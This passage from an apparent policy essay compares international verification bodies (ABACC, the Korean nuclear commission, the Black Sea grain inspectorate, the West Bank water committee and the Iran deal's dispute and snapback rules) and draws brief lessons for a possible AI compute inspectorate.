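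The compromise made technical sense because uranium enters and leaves a centrifuge through pipes. An inspector looking for diversion has most reason to examine those pipes, while a competitor would presumably care more about the rotor inside. The 1991 treaty already allowed a state to ask for a special accounting boundary around a commercially sensitive step, with inspectors measuring what crosses it. The state could also show inspectors sensitive designs on its own premises instead of handing over copies. An AI inspector could similarly measure the traffic in and out of a cluster without seeing the model.

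Although Brazil was refusing access, it also had a reason to settle. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that the dispute was holding up the plant's operation. Even then, Brazil did not inaugurate the plant until May 2006, according to Morrison's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*.

Brazil negotiated with both ABACC and the IAEA, but its public quarrel was with the IAEA. The Resende case is therefore good evidence that the four-party system can handle a dispute over secrets, but much weaker evidence about what ABACC would do in a dispute between Argentina and Brazil.

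### Fuel for Brazil's submarine

Brazil's navy is designing a nuclear-powered submarine with conventional weapons, and Brazil is now negotiating over fuel that inspectors may be unable to see for months. The 1991 treaty allows this use but replaces the normal safeguards with "special procedures" while the fuel is in the vessel. Brazil must tell the IAEA, through ABACC, what it intends and promise not to make weapons from the fuel during that period. The IAEA learns the total quantity and composition of the material, and normal inspections resume once the fuel returns to ordinary use. The arrangement cannot give the IAEA a right to approve the submarine or to learn classified details about it.

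Talks on these procedures began in late May 2022, according to the Arms Control Association. A year later the IAEA (2023) recorded Brazil's assurances that the fuel would not go to weapons and that its use would not conflict with earlier agreements. The IAEA (2024) recorded the same assurances. In May 2026 Brazil said it was still developing the procedures with the two agencies. It also said that senior officials from both had visited the relevant facilities, and that the submarine would use low-enriched uranium and posed no proliferation risk.

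Low enrichment reduces the risk, since the fuel would need further enrichment before use in a bomb, but Brazil owns enrichment plants. Critics also worry about the precedent. An article in InDepthNews argues that exempting naval fuel creates a two-tier system, with weaker checks for countries that have nuclear-powered submarines. Australia is negotiating its own procedures for submarines it will get with American and British help, and Stewart (2022) expected its talks and Brazil's to complicate each other.

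The talks have lasted more than four years, perhaps without anyone stalling. Brazil has been developing the submarine for decades, and delay does neither side much harm while there is no reactor to fuel. The pressure that helped to settle Resende will come only when the navy has a vessel ready for fuel. By then Brazil will have spent a great deal of money and will find it harder to change the design to suit inspectors.

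### The Korean Joint Nuclear Control Commission

On 31 December 1991 the two Koreas agreed on a declaration that banned nuclear weapons from the peninsula, along with plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used fuel. To verify it, each side would inspect places it chose on the other's territory, if the other side agreed to them. A Joint Nuclear Control Commission would work out the procedures. The host could therefore refuse a site, or prevent all inspections by never agreeing to the procedures.

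The two Koreas disagreed over the commission's mandate before it existed. In February 1992 the North proposed that the commission also take "joint actions" against nuclear threats from outside the peninsula, apparently meaning Japan, according to the Los Angeles Times article *North Adds New Demand in Koreans' Nuclear Talks* (1992). A few days before the commission first met in March, the two sides agreed to start inspections within three months. But their accord did not seem to bind the North to a strict schedule, unlike the later nuclear deal with Iran, which set a timetable for access. It also did not mention Yongbyon, the North's main nuclear complex. The Christian Science Monitor's *Two Koreas Launch Joint Nuclear Committee* reported fears in Seoul that the North was stalling while it finished a bomb or hid the evidence.

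The second meeting ended on 1 April with little progress. General Robert Riscassi, the American commander of the allied forces in South Korea, told Congress soon afterwards that the inspections were supposed to include challenge inspections of suspect nuclear facilities and military bases. Morse reported for the US Information Agency that the two Koreas had no firm agreement on how to carry them out.

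The North would not accept mutual inspections. According to The Independent, a South Korean official said after another fruitless meeting that the North maintained the only remaining task was to inspect American bases in the South and confirm that they held no nuclear weapons. The demand had some logic, because the declaration covered the whole peninsula and any nuclear weapons in the South would have been American. But Seoul could not open American bases without Washington's consent, and the North was offering the South nothing in return. An IAEA team was arriving in the North during the meeting, so Pyongyang could claim that inspectors were already dealing with its plants.

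Both sides then made Team Spirit, a large joint exercise by American and South Korean forces, part of the dispute. The allies had not held it in 1992, but in October they announced plans for the next one because of concern about the North's nuclear programme, and the North walked out of the inspection talks, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear-Inspection Issue Sets Back Korean Talks*. American officials replied that they would withdraw no more troops from the South until they were satisfied with the North's openness.

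Both sides linked inspections to other disputes. The allies treated the exercise and the troop withdrawals as things to trade for inspections, and the North treated the inspection talks as something to withhold in protest. According to the CIA, the North had earlier threatened to boycott talks about joint sports teams over the 1991 exercise. Team Spirit had more to do with nuclear inspections than with sport, since the North regarded American forces as the main threat to it. But calling off the exercise would not have settled how inspectors would get into Yongbyon.

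The commission met for the last time in January 1993, according to NTI's *Joint Declaration of South and North Korea on the Denuclearization*. The North had meanwhile come into conflict with the IAEA by refusing "special inspections", which go beyond routine ones. In March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the pact under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons. Its diplomats' conditions for returning included inspection of the American bases and an end to the Team Spirit exercise. In January 1994 South Korea said it would hold that year's exercise unless the North admitted international inspectors. The bargaining had continued after the commission stopped meeting, but it was now over IAEA inspections.

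### Explanations for the difference

Better staffing probably doesn't explain why ABACC succeeded and the Korean commission failed. ABACC has experienced inspectors and a secretariat that mixes the two nationalities, but the Korean commission never got as far as having procedures for inspectors to follow, so better inspectors could not have made a difference. The Soviet and American commissioners of the 1980s were also well qualified, and they still could not resolve the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar. ABACC's staffing may explain why its inspections are competent, and perhaps why they have lasted, but Argentina and Brazil had decided to inspect each other before they hired anyone.

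The IAEA had inspectors in North Korea as well, so its involvement explains less of the difference between the two cases than it first seems to. ABACC also began its own inspections in 1992, two years before the four-party agreement took effect. The IAEA was already monitoring some plants in the region under older agreements, but it was not yet checking ABACC's work. The IAEA's relationship with the bilateral body may matter more than its presence. In South America it builds on ABACC's accounts, so a country that obstructs one agency has trouble with both. In Korea the two sets of inspections were separate, and the North could use one as an excuse to avoid the other.

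North Korea's case also shows a weakness in the South American safeguards. The threat of a report to the Security Council works on a government that wants to remain in good standing, as Brazil did because it wanted to open a commercial plant and sell fuel abroad. North Korea instead announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty when the IAEA pressed it.

The order of events fits the outcomes better. Argentina and Brazil had a common accounting system and had agreed to reciprocal inspections before they created ABACC, so ABACC's commission only had to run and improve them. The two Koreas created their commission first and told it to invent the rules. At every meeting they negotiated again over whether to have inspections at all, and when they failed to agree, the sites stayed closed. That suited the North, and each failure gave both governments another chance to bring up military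 exercises and troops.

Argentina and Brazil could agree on rules partly because they had already reconciled politically. By 1991 they had years of joint declarations behind them and little to fight about. The Koreas had an armed border, and the Nautilus Institute (2015) describes security cooperation in their region at the time as practically non-existent. Dunlap's history complicates this explanation a little, because Argentine and Brazilian nuclear officials made progress in the 1970s, before their governments became friends. Early technical contact may have helped to produce the reconciliation, or both may have happened because neither country badly wanted a bomb.

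The task was easier in South America as well. ABACC mostly checks facilities the two countries have declared, whereas the Korean commission had to arrange access to suspect sites and military bases, some of them belonging to a third country. If the North was hiding weapons work, as officials in Seoul feared, it had reason to reject any effective procedure, regardless of who drafted it or when.

Argentina and Brazil had agreed on rules in advance, had already reconciled and had nothing to hide, while the Koreas probably met none of these conditions. The comparison therefore cannot show which condition explains the different outcomes. The INF Treaty offers a partial check. The United States and the Soviet Union were still adversaries in 1987, yet they wrote detailed inspection rules into the treaty, and inspectors from each country visited the other's missile sites. This suggests that inspections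 can work between rivals who have not reconciled if they agree on the rules first. However, Gorbachev had already decided to give up the missiles, while North Korea's leaders had not decided to give up Yongbyon.

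## Approvals withheld for other concessions: Ukrainian grain ships and West Bank water

Unlike the Korean commission, which never began inspecting, the Joint Coordination Centre (JCC) in Istanbul began inspections within days of its founding in July 2022, although two of its members were at war with each other. For almost a year its Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish and United Nations staff inspected ships carrying Ukrainian grain across the Black Sea. The members had agreed on what the inspectors should look for, but they still had to approve every ship. By the spring of 2023 Russia was openly withholding approvals to get concessions on its own exports.

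### From registration to departure

Russia's invasion in February 2022 halted commercial shipping from Ukraine's Black Sea ports. On 22 July, Russia, Ukraine and Turkey signed the United Nations' *Initiative on the Safe Transportation of Grain and Foodstuffs from Ukrainian Ports*, which reopened three of them: Odesa, Chornomorsk and Yuzhny (Pivdennyi). The parties promised not to attack merchant ships that took part. They would check the ships in Istanbul for unauthorised cargo and people.

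The inspectors therefore had a narrow claim to verify. According to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions*, they compared the cargo and crew on board with the information the centre had received. They had no mandate to check a ship's insurance or compliance with other shipping rules.

A ship's owner applied through the Ukrainian port authorities, and Ukraine proposed a list of ships each day. The four delegations had to agree to register a ship before it could take part. They then had to agree on the day's inspection plan, which named the ships to inspect. Each inspection team had members from all four delegations. Once a team had cleared the empty ship, the ship sailed to Ukraine through an agreed corridor, on a schedule the delegations had also approved. It loaded its cargo and returned to Turkish waters for a second inspection.

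One delegation could hold up a ship at any of these steps. It could refuse to register the ship, reject the day's plan, or send fewer inspectors, which limited the number of teams because each team needed someone from every delegation. On board, its inspectors could work slowly or object to the ship's papers. The agreement set no deadline for approving a ship and named nobody the other delegations could appeal to.

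The agreement as a whole did favour continuing by default. After 120 days it could renew automatically for the same period, unless any one party gave notice that it wanted to end or change it. Russia could therefore use each renewal date to set conditions.

### Inspections and exports

The UN published figures throughout, so this slowdown is much easier to study than the private Soviet-American commissions. In the table, the inspection averages up to May 2023 come from an update by the United Nations (2023). The averages for June and July and all the shipping data come from the United Nations' *Operational update from the Office of the UN Coordinator* (2023). The last column shows each month's exports divided by the number of ships that left.

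| Month | Completed inspections per day | Ships leaving Ukraine | Exports (million tonnes) | Average cargo (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 4.1 | 63 | 1.57 | 25 |
| September | 10.4 | 178 | 3.91 | 22 |
| October | 10.6 | 180 | 4.24 | 24 |
| November | 7.3 | 85 | 2.61 | 31 |
| December | 6.5 | 106 | 3.74 | 35 |
| January 2023 | 5.6 | 78 | 3.02 | 39 |
| February | 5.3 | 83 | 3.39 | 41 |
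| March | 5.6 | 88 | 3.93 | 45 |
| April | 4.0 | 64 | 2.79 | 44 |
| May | 3.1 | 33 | 1.33 | 40 |
| June | 2.0 | 38 | 2.02 | 53 |
| July (to the 14th) | 0.8 | 7 | 0.25 | 36 |

Some figures published at the time covered only part of a month. *Ukrainian grain ship inspections decreased by half since October* (Keaten, 2023) gave 5.3 inspections a day for January, with eleven days of the month left. *Update from the Office of the UN Coordinator* (United Nations, 2023) gave 2.9 a day for the first eight days of May.

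Between October and March, inspections fell by 47 per cent but exports by only 7 per cent, because the average cargo almost doubled. *Ukraine cites Russian delays as grain corridor vessel inspections fall* (Belikova, 2023) reports that inspectors tended to take ships of more than 15,000 tonnes first. Much of the winter slowdown is therefore not visible in the tonnage figures, and the fall in inspections exaggerates its effect on the food supply. After March, bigger ships could no longer make up the difference, and May's exports were about a third of March's.

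Grain traders lost money while the ships they had hired waited. The ship Akson Sara waited nearly six weeks for clearance on the way in, then waited again on the way out. Its cargo of corn was worth about $9 million, and its agent estimated that the trader had to pay the shipowner an extra $1 million (Choursina and Quinn, 2023, *Ukraine Grain Deal Misses Target as Russia Slow-Walks Ship Checks*).

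Ukraine's estimate of the total exports it lost to Russian delays looks too high. A Ukrainian ministry said in April that delays since November had cut exports by 15 to 18 million tonnes, the transport news site CFTS reported. The goal was 5 million tonnes a month, and exports from November to mid-April fell roughly 9 million tonnes short of it. The ministry's figure would be right only if the ports could have shipped far more than the goal.

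### Congestion or stalling

Ukraine and the United States accused Russia of slowing the inspections on purpose. A Russian diplomat in Geneva told Keaten, "That's simply not true." In its *Press release on implementation of the Istanbul agreements* (2023), the Russian Foreign Ministry blamed Ukrainian companies for chartering ships without following the registration rules. The UN said more than 100 ships were waiting off Turkey, whereas the ministry counted 64 in the ports and inspection zones, leaving out those the JCC had yet to register.

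Some of the congestion had practical causes. The United Nations (2022) reported some 120 ships due for inspection on 7 October, when inspections were close to their peak, although the Ukrainian infrastructure ministry said that the backlog began in November. Demand from shipowners to join grew faster than the centre could add teams. More than 50 times, inspectors could not finish at the first attempt because the ship was not ready. Bad weather stopped work on some days in the following months, and a UN spokeswoman cited staff changes and doubts about whether the parties would renew the deal in November.

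The number of teams is harder to explain in this way. The JCC had five teams in late October and usually three from November. Ukraine said that Russia had made the cut without giving a reason. According to Reuters' *Russia denies slowing inspections for Ukraine grain ships* (2022), Russia's ambassador to Turkey, Aleksey Erkhov, replied that the deal required only three teams. He said that Russia staffed one or two more every day, because of the number of ships, as "a gesture of goodwill". The published agreement does not mention three teams and leaves the number of staff for the parties to agree, so Erkhov must have had some other document or understanding in mind. His account of the extra teams also conflicts with the UN spokeswoman's statement that three teams had operated in the previous two weeks, when about 100 ships were waiting.

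The Russian inspectors' conduct on board is also open to interpretation. Ruslan Sakhautdinov, a Ukrainian inspector, told Choursina and Quinn that his Russian colleagues pored over fuel gauges and the crew's belongings and stopped work at 3.30pm, which ended inspections for the day. A Ukrainian grain trader said that the Russians had called off inspections over the nationality of a crew. But the centre's procedures required inspectors to check crew lists and fuel consumption, and they had been sent to look for smuggled weapons, so it is hard to prove that their checks were excessive.

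The centre worked without the Russians for a few days. Russia suspended its participation on 29 October after a drone attack on its fleet at Sevastopol, which it blamed on Ukraine. The next day the joint teams finished 11 inspections. The UN and Turkey then proposed sending out ten teams of their own, and Ukraine agreed. These teams completed 46 inspections on 31 October, the United Nations (2022) reported, and another 36 on 1 November.

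If all ten teams worked on 31 October, each inspected four or five ships, roughly twice as many as in early October, when four or five teams together inspected about 11 a day. The centre could therefore have cleared the queue in days if the only limits had been the number of ships and the hours of daylight.

The emergency teams' faster pace does not show that the Russians had been working slowly in bad faith. The teams left out the Ukrainians as well, and they inspected only outbound ships, many of which had been waiting for some time and may have been well prepared. The teams may also have been less thorough. Erkhov told Reuters that inspections could be shortened "only by formalizing the approach", apparently meaning that they would become a formality. A government that fears arms smuggling has reason to prefer slow inspections, and the other delegations had no agreed standard of thoroughness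 to hold Russia to.

The evidence from the spring is much clearer. The average inspection took 2 hours and 12 minutes in February, 3 hours and 27 minutes in May and 4 hours and 12 minutes in July. The share taking more than three hours rose from one in ten in January to more than half in May. Neither larger ships nor inexperience explains the slowdown, since the average cargo was slightly smaller in May than in March and the centre had by then been inspecting ships for most of a year.

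Inspections also stopped entirely on 11 April, on two days the following week and on the first four days of June because the delegations could not agree on which ships to inspect. In April, Ukraine said that the Russians had rejected its list and were picking ships from the queue themselves. According to Fastmarkets' *Russia restates its demands for grain deal extension*, Russia accused Ukrainian port authorities of making money by moving ships up the queue. If that was true, Russia had a legitimate complaint about the list, but it responded by stopping all the ships, including those whose owners had paid nobody.

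In early May, the deal's approaching expiry on 18 May added to the delays. Russia said it would register ships only if their owners guaranteed to finish by then, according to TradeWinds. When the parties extended the deal, Russia agreed to resume inspections for ships going to Odesa and Chornomorsk, but not for those going to Yuzhny.

Congestion in Turkish waters would have delayed ships for all three ports, but the JCC had registered none for Yuzhny since 29 April, although that port had handled more than a third of the exports. The United Nations (2023) announced on 1 June that Russia had told the JCC it would limit registrations for Yuzhny as long as Russian ammonia was not being exported from there. At least for Yuzhny, nobody then had to infer Russia's motive from inspection times.

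By July, missing approvals had replaced slow inspections as the main problem. The delegations had approved no new ships since 27 June, and 29 applications were waiting. The teams completed only 11 inspections in the first two weeks of July, all of ships leaving Ukraine, because they had hardly anything else to inspect. Anyone who looked only at the inspection rate might have recommended hiring more inspectors, which would have made no difference.

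### Ammonia, a bank and the parallel agreement

Before the war, Russia sent ammonia, a raw material for fertiliser, by pipeline from Togliatti to Yuzhny. The grain agreement explicitly covered exports of "fertilizers, including ammonia", but no ammonia was ever shipped under it. Russia argued that ammonia exports should have started at the same time as grain exports, without further conditions.

In January, Russia's Foreign Ministry also accused Ukraine of refusing to let the pipeline reopen without political concessions, including the release of prisoners of war. If so, Ukraine was demanding something in return for an export that the agreement already allowed, much as Russia later did with the ships for Yuzhny. The dispute became harder to resolve in June, when there were reports of damage to the pipeline.

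Russia's other demands had less to do with the JCC. In April it said it would not discuss extending the deal beyond 18 May without progress on five problems, according to TASS. Besides the pipeline, it wanted its state agricultural bank, Rosselkhozbank, reconnected to SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. It also wanted imports of farm machinery and spare parts to resume, restrictions on insurance and access to ports to end, and the frozen assets of Russian food and fertiliser companies to be released.

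These demands came from a second agreement Russia had signed in Istanbul the same day, a three-year memorandum in which UN officials agreed to help Russia export its food and fertiliser. Russia said the two agreements formed a package and that the UN and Western governments had honoured only one of them.

Part of the complaint was fair. Western sanctions did not target Russian food or fertiliser, but Keaten reported that many shipping companies and insurers had either refused to deal with Russia or charged much more. Official assurances that the trade was legal were of little use to exporters who could not insure their cargo. Russia also said that it had offered to give poor countries 262,000 tonnes of fertiliser stuck in European ports, and that after more than four months only one shipment of 20,000 tonnes had left, for Malawi.

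But in the memorandum the UN had pledged only to work towards easier exports, according to the Polish research centre OSW (2023), which was less than Russia was demanding. The UN could not order a bank or an insurer to do business with Russia, and Ukraine, whose ships were waiting, could not reconnect Rosselkhozbank. The grain agreement does not mention the memorandum or make the approval of ships depend on it.

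Western governments had more power over the bank, and the pressure had some effect on them. The European Union considered letting Rosselkhozbank set up a subsidiary that could reconnect to the financial system, according to a Financial Times report cited in European Pravda's *Russia Sees No Grounds to Extend "Grain Deal"* (2023). Russia wanted the bank itself reconnected. By stopping ships in Istanbul, it had got governments with no seat in the JCC to discuss relaxing a sanction. It also published a list of its conditions, which it had not done when it called off the New START commission over broader political disputes the previous November.

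Russia's demand about ammonia concerned part of the JCC's mandate, and Russia could reasonably say that it was getting nothing from a deal meant to serve both sides. Its demand to reconnect a bank, however, had no bearing on whether a particular ship was carrying weapons. Russia treated both as reasons not to register ships or renew the agreement, and the JCC had no rule that allowed it to accept one reason and reject the other.

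### The UN's remedies and the end of the deal

The UN's boldest remedy was to inspect ships without Russia in the autumn of 2022. The inspections worked, but they could not replace Russia's promise not to attack. Russia's ambassador to the UN, Vassily Nebenzia, told the Security Council that Russia did not consider decisions made without it binding and could not let ships pass unimpeded without its inspection, PortNews reported. Ships still sailed on 31 October and 1 November, but the centre planned no movements for 2 November. The UN described the inspections as "a temporary and extraordinary measure" (United Nations, 2022).

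Russia returned on 3 November, after Ukraine agreed not to attack the shipping corridor, according to Keaten. The other delegations' brief success may have made returning easier, since Russia's absence had not stopped the grain. The UN did not try to proceed without Russia again in 2023, when the Russian delegation was still attending and so was harder to replace than one that had left.

The other remedies needed Russia's consent. When inspections stopped in April, the UN and Turkey mediated, and after two days of talks the delegations agreed on new ships. In May, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed ways to restart the ammonia pipeline. The two sides' deputy ministers discussed his proposals in Istanbul, but Russia repeated that the exports should begin without preconditions. By June the UN was asking the parties to commit to open access to all three ports, more inspections,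 predictable registration and the resumption of ammonia exports. Each of these would have addressed a cause of the delays, and the last would have given Russia something it wanted, but there was no penalty for refusing any of them.

Publishing the figures did not help much either. For months the UN reported falling inspection rates without saying who was responsible, and urged "all parties" to do better. It probably had to be tactful while it was mediating. Its statement of 1 June named Russia, but the rate kept falling.

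The renewals became shorter, from 120 days in November 2022 to about two months each in March and May 2023, which brought the next round of demands closer. On 17 July Russia announced that it would not renew again. The corridor would close the next day and the JCC would disband, according to TASS's *Russian foreign ministry says grain deal terminates on July 18*. Russia also withdrew its guarantees for ships in the north-western Black Sea and said it would consider returning once it saw real results on its demands.

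In less than a year the deal had moved 32.8 million tonnes of food from Ukraine on about 1,000 voyages, a considerable achievement for enemies at war. It also shows that members can hold up a joint body's work to win other concessions even when the question the body must answer is clear and narrow. The delegations quarrelled about which ships the teams could inspect, and seldom argued publicly about what a team had found in a ship's hold. An AI inspectorate that needed every member's consent before each visit to a data centre would be open to the same tactic.

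### The Israeli-Palestinian Joint Water Committee

Palestinians had long made a similar complaint about the Joint Water Committee in the West Bank. Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization created it in 1995 under the interim agreement often called Oslo II, which gave the two sides equal numbers of members and required consensus for every decision. New wells, pipelines and sewage works needed the committee's approval. It did not verify claims about either side's conduct, so its history is relevant here only as evidence about withholding approvals to gain other concessions.

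Each side had a veto, but Israel could usually wait longer for an agreement because it controlled most of the land and much of the water supply, while the Palestinians urgently needed new sources. In the large part of the West Bank under full Israeli control, Palestinian projects also needed a permit from the Israeli military administration, even after the committee had approved them.

*Cooperation, Domination and Colonisation* (2013), by the British political scientist Jan Selby, examines the committee's records of applications. Selby found that the Palestinian members had approved almost every Israeli application for water projects serving settlements, while Israel had approved a much smaller share of Palestinian applications, especially for wells. He argued that Israel had made its approval of Palestinian projects conditional on Palestinian approval of settlement projects. To get water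 for their own towns, the Palestinians were therefore being asked to give formal consent to projects for settlements they regard as illegal.

The approval rates are consistent with such a trade but cannot prove it. A new well draws on an aquifer that both populations use, so a hydrologist could have good reasons to reject it. Israeli officials have replied that the Palestinians failed to build many projects that the committee had approved, drilled wells without permission and left much of their sewage untreated. Those charges could explain why Israel refused particular wells, but not why a Palestinian pipeline should have to wait for a settlement's.

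The committee stopped functioning in 2010 because the Palestinians refused to approve any more settlement projects. This also held up Palestinian projects. In January 2017 the two sides agreed to revive it with a smaller mandate. Each could now lay pipes and build supply networks without the other's approval, but new wells still needed consent. This removed the most obvious opportunity for a trade, since neither side could hold up the other's pipes in the committee anymore. The Palestinians also lost their veto over water lines to the settlements, and they still needed Israeli permits to lay their own pipes in the areas under full Israeli control.

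## The Iran nuclear deal's deadlines and automatic sanctions

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to prevent the kind of stalling that later held up grain ships in Istanbul. They put a time limit on almost every disagreement and arranged for sanctions to return if the UN Security Council failed to act.

The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. The UN Security Council had first acted against Iran after the IAEA's Board of Governors reported it in 2006 for not cooperating with an investigation, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia or China could have vetoed the Council's earlier sanctions, and Western governments did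 not want to depend on their votes again.

### The Joint Commission

The eight participants each had one vote in a Joint Commission, whose rules are in *Annex IV*, published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. The commission was to meet every three months, within a week if any member asked, and within three days if the matter was urgent. The rules named New York, Vienna and Geneva as meeting places, which left less room to argue over a venue than in the New START commission.

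Most of the commission's decisions required consensus. In the Soviet-American commissions this rule had protected the suspected party, but here it often worked against Iran, which needed approval for the new design of its reactor at Arak and for prototypes of new centrifuges. If the members deadlocked, Iran could not go ahead. It had some protection against delay, because it could file a complaint if the review of the reactor design took more than three months.

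A working group reviewed sales of nuclear-related equipment to Iran on a stricter timetable. Its members had at most 30 working days to object to a proposed sale, and silence counted as approval. The proposal then went to the Security Council, which had five working days to vote it down. One objection in the working group could still stop a sale, since an appeal to the full commission needed consensus, but a government had to make that objection openly.

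Decisions on inspectors' access to suspected sites needed five of the eight votes. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union together held five, so they could outvote Iran, Russia and China. The rules required no quorum, so Iran could not have prevented a vote by staying away.

### Access within 24 days

The procedure for suspected sites in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) covered places that Iran had not declared to the IAEA. Iran agreed to separate rules for its declared plants, including daily access at Natanz, its main enrichment site.

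Suppose the IAEA suspected that a warehouse near Tehran held undeclared uranium. It would first tell Iran the basis for its concern and ask for an explanation, with no deadline for this stage. If the agency was not satisfied with the explanation, it could request access in writing and give its reasons. The deadlines ran from that request.

Iran and the IAEA then had 14 days to reach an arrangement. Iran could propose an alternative to a visit, such as taking samples outside the building, and the agency had to consider it promptly. If they failed to agree, the Joint Commission had seven days to advise, by consensus or by five votes, on what Iran should do. Iran then had three days to comply, which brought the total to 24 days.

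Only the IAEA could start the procedure. A government with its own suspicions had to persuade the agency first. And if Iran still refused on the twenty-fourth day, the commission could not send anyone through the gate. The other members would have had to begin the deal's general procedure for disputes, which had deadlines of its own:

| Who considers the complaint | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Joint Commission | 15 days |
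| Foreign ministers, an advisory board, or both at the same time | 15 days |
| Joint Commission again, with the board's opinion | 5 days |
| Security Council | 30 days |

These stages total 65 days, so a refusal at the warehouse could have brought back sanctions about three months after the request for access. The advisory board had one member from each side of the dispute and one independent member, and its opinion was not binding. The commission's members could extend the first two stages by consensus. If the commission failed to agree, a complaining government that was still dissatisfied and thought the breach significant could take the complaint to the Security Council.

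### A veto for the accuser

Normally, the Security Council imposes sanctions by a resolution that needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members. If France had accused Iran under that rule, Russia could have vetoed the sanctions.

Resolution 2231 required the Council to vote within 30 days of a complaint on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. If the Council did not adopt one, the provisions of six earlier resolutions came back into force at midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day.

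Under this rule, if France accused Iran, Russia would vote to keep the sanctions lifted, and so might the 13 other members. France would then veto the resolution, and the sanctions would return. Russia could not veto their return, because it would not require a resolution. The Council could still "decide otherwise", but France could veto that decision too. The effect resembles reverse consensus, except that one permanent member is enough to let the penalty go ahead.

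The accuser only had to believe that the breach was significant and describe its efforts to resolve the dispute, and no court or panel had to agree. The accuser could call off the process within the 30 days by telling the Council that the problem was solved, so it had a month to bargain. Companies that had signed contracts with Iran before sanctions returned had some protection if the business followed the rules.

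Russia and China accepted all this when the Council adopted the resolution unanimously, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The resolution was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect.

### The American withdrawal and the attempt of 2020

In 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and reimposed American sanctions. Iran could complain to the Joint Commission, but the deal's most powerful penalty, the return of UN sanctions, was no use to Iran as the complainant because those sanctions would fall on Iran itself. It could only respond by abandoning some or all of its own commitments, and from 2019 it exceeded one limit after another.

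The withdrawal also weakened the access procedure. It left four Western members, one short of the five votes required, and Annex IV contained no rule for lowering the threshold. They would have needed China, Russia or Iran to vote with them, but no dispute over access reached a vote. When Iran kept the IAEA out of two suspected sites for several months in 2020, the 24-day limit did not apply because the agency had asked for access under its ordinary inspection rules.

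Britain, France and Germany began the general dispute procedure against Iran in early 2020. The European Union's foreign policy chief, who coordinated the commission, extended the time limits. For more than five years the three governments did not take their complaint to the Security Council, because they still hoped to save the deal and completing the procedure would probably have ended it.

Later in 2020 the United States tried to bring back the UN sanctions itself. It had left the deal, but Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant, and it argued that this gave it the right to restore them. Most of the Council replied that a government could not leave a deal and keep the right to enforce it. The Council held no vote on keeping the sanctions lifted. Washington announced that they had returned, but almost everyone else carried on as if they had not. According to a UN report reproduced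 by Iran Watch, an American website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, the remaining participants still considered the resolution "fully in force". The sanctions were supposed to return automatically, but this still depended on agreement about who could start the process.

### The European trigger of August 2025

By 2025 Iran's breach was easy to measure. The deal limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent, but Iran had accumulated about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. In June, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA.

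The three European governments also faced a deadline. The procedure took 30 days, so a complaint made after about 18 September could not have brought back sanctions before the resolution expired. They complained in late August and offered to delay the return of sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. The first two conditions concerned verification, but the governments also used the procedure to press for talks, which was a diplomatic demand.

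South Korea held the Council's presidency in September and proposed the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, as the rules required, but abstained in the vote. Only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted in favour on 19 September (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). Nine countries voted against it and Guyana also abstained. The resolution was five votes short, so it would have failed even if no country had veto power.

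A week later Russia and China asked the Council to delay the sanctions by six months. The members split the same way, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions were due to return at 8pm in New York on 27 September, Reuters reported in *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025).

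Iran, Russia and China refused to accept the result. Before the first vote, the Russian representative said there was no legal, political or procedural reason to use the mechanism, and called the three European countries "chronic violators" (the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). Iran and its allies also said the Europeans had not completed the dispute procedure first. The Europeans could cite the complaint they had opened in 2020, but the extensions made it debatable whether they had ever completed the procedure.

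China and Russia also argue that the matter ended when the resolution expired in October. This adds little to their case, because the resolution would not expire if the old sanctions had already returned. The dispute therefore depends on whether the August complaint was valid. The wording favours the Europeans, because it required a participating state to believe that Iran had committed a significant breach but did not require that state to have complied with the deal itself. However, the Europeans had rejected an argument based on the resolution's literal wording in 2020. They can reply that the United States had left the deal and they had not, which is a real difference. Nobody had the power to settle this dispute, whereas the treaty covering Argentina and Brazil would have allowed arbitrators to settle most disputes of this kind.

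### Sanctions without a committee

Although the rule could restore the old sanctions without Russian or Chinese help, it could not force the Council to staff the bodies that monitor them. The restored resolutions provided for a sanctions committee and a panel of experts. By September 2026, a year after it was re-established, the committee had not met, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*.

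Russia and China obstructed the Iran sanctions committee and its expert panel at several points. The Council could not agree on a chair for the committee, and the dispute delayed the appointment of chairs for its other committees. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* reports that Pakistan suggested dealing with the Iran committee separately so that the rest could proceed. In April 2026 Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the expert panel, diplomats told The National (*Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). The panel still had no members on 17 September, when Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend its mandate for a year, which had received 11 votes.

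The two countries could block the extension because it required a new decision, unlike the return of sanctions. They say they are refusing to take part in an illegal body. The American representative accused them of trying to hide their own dealings with Iran, which the experts might have exposed. Either motive would explain the veto, and each government may have had both.

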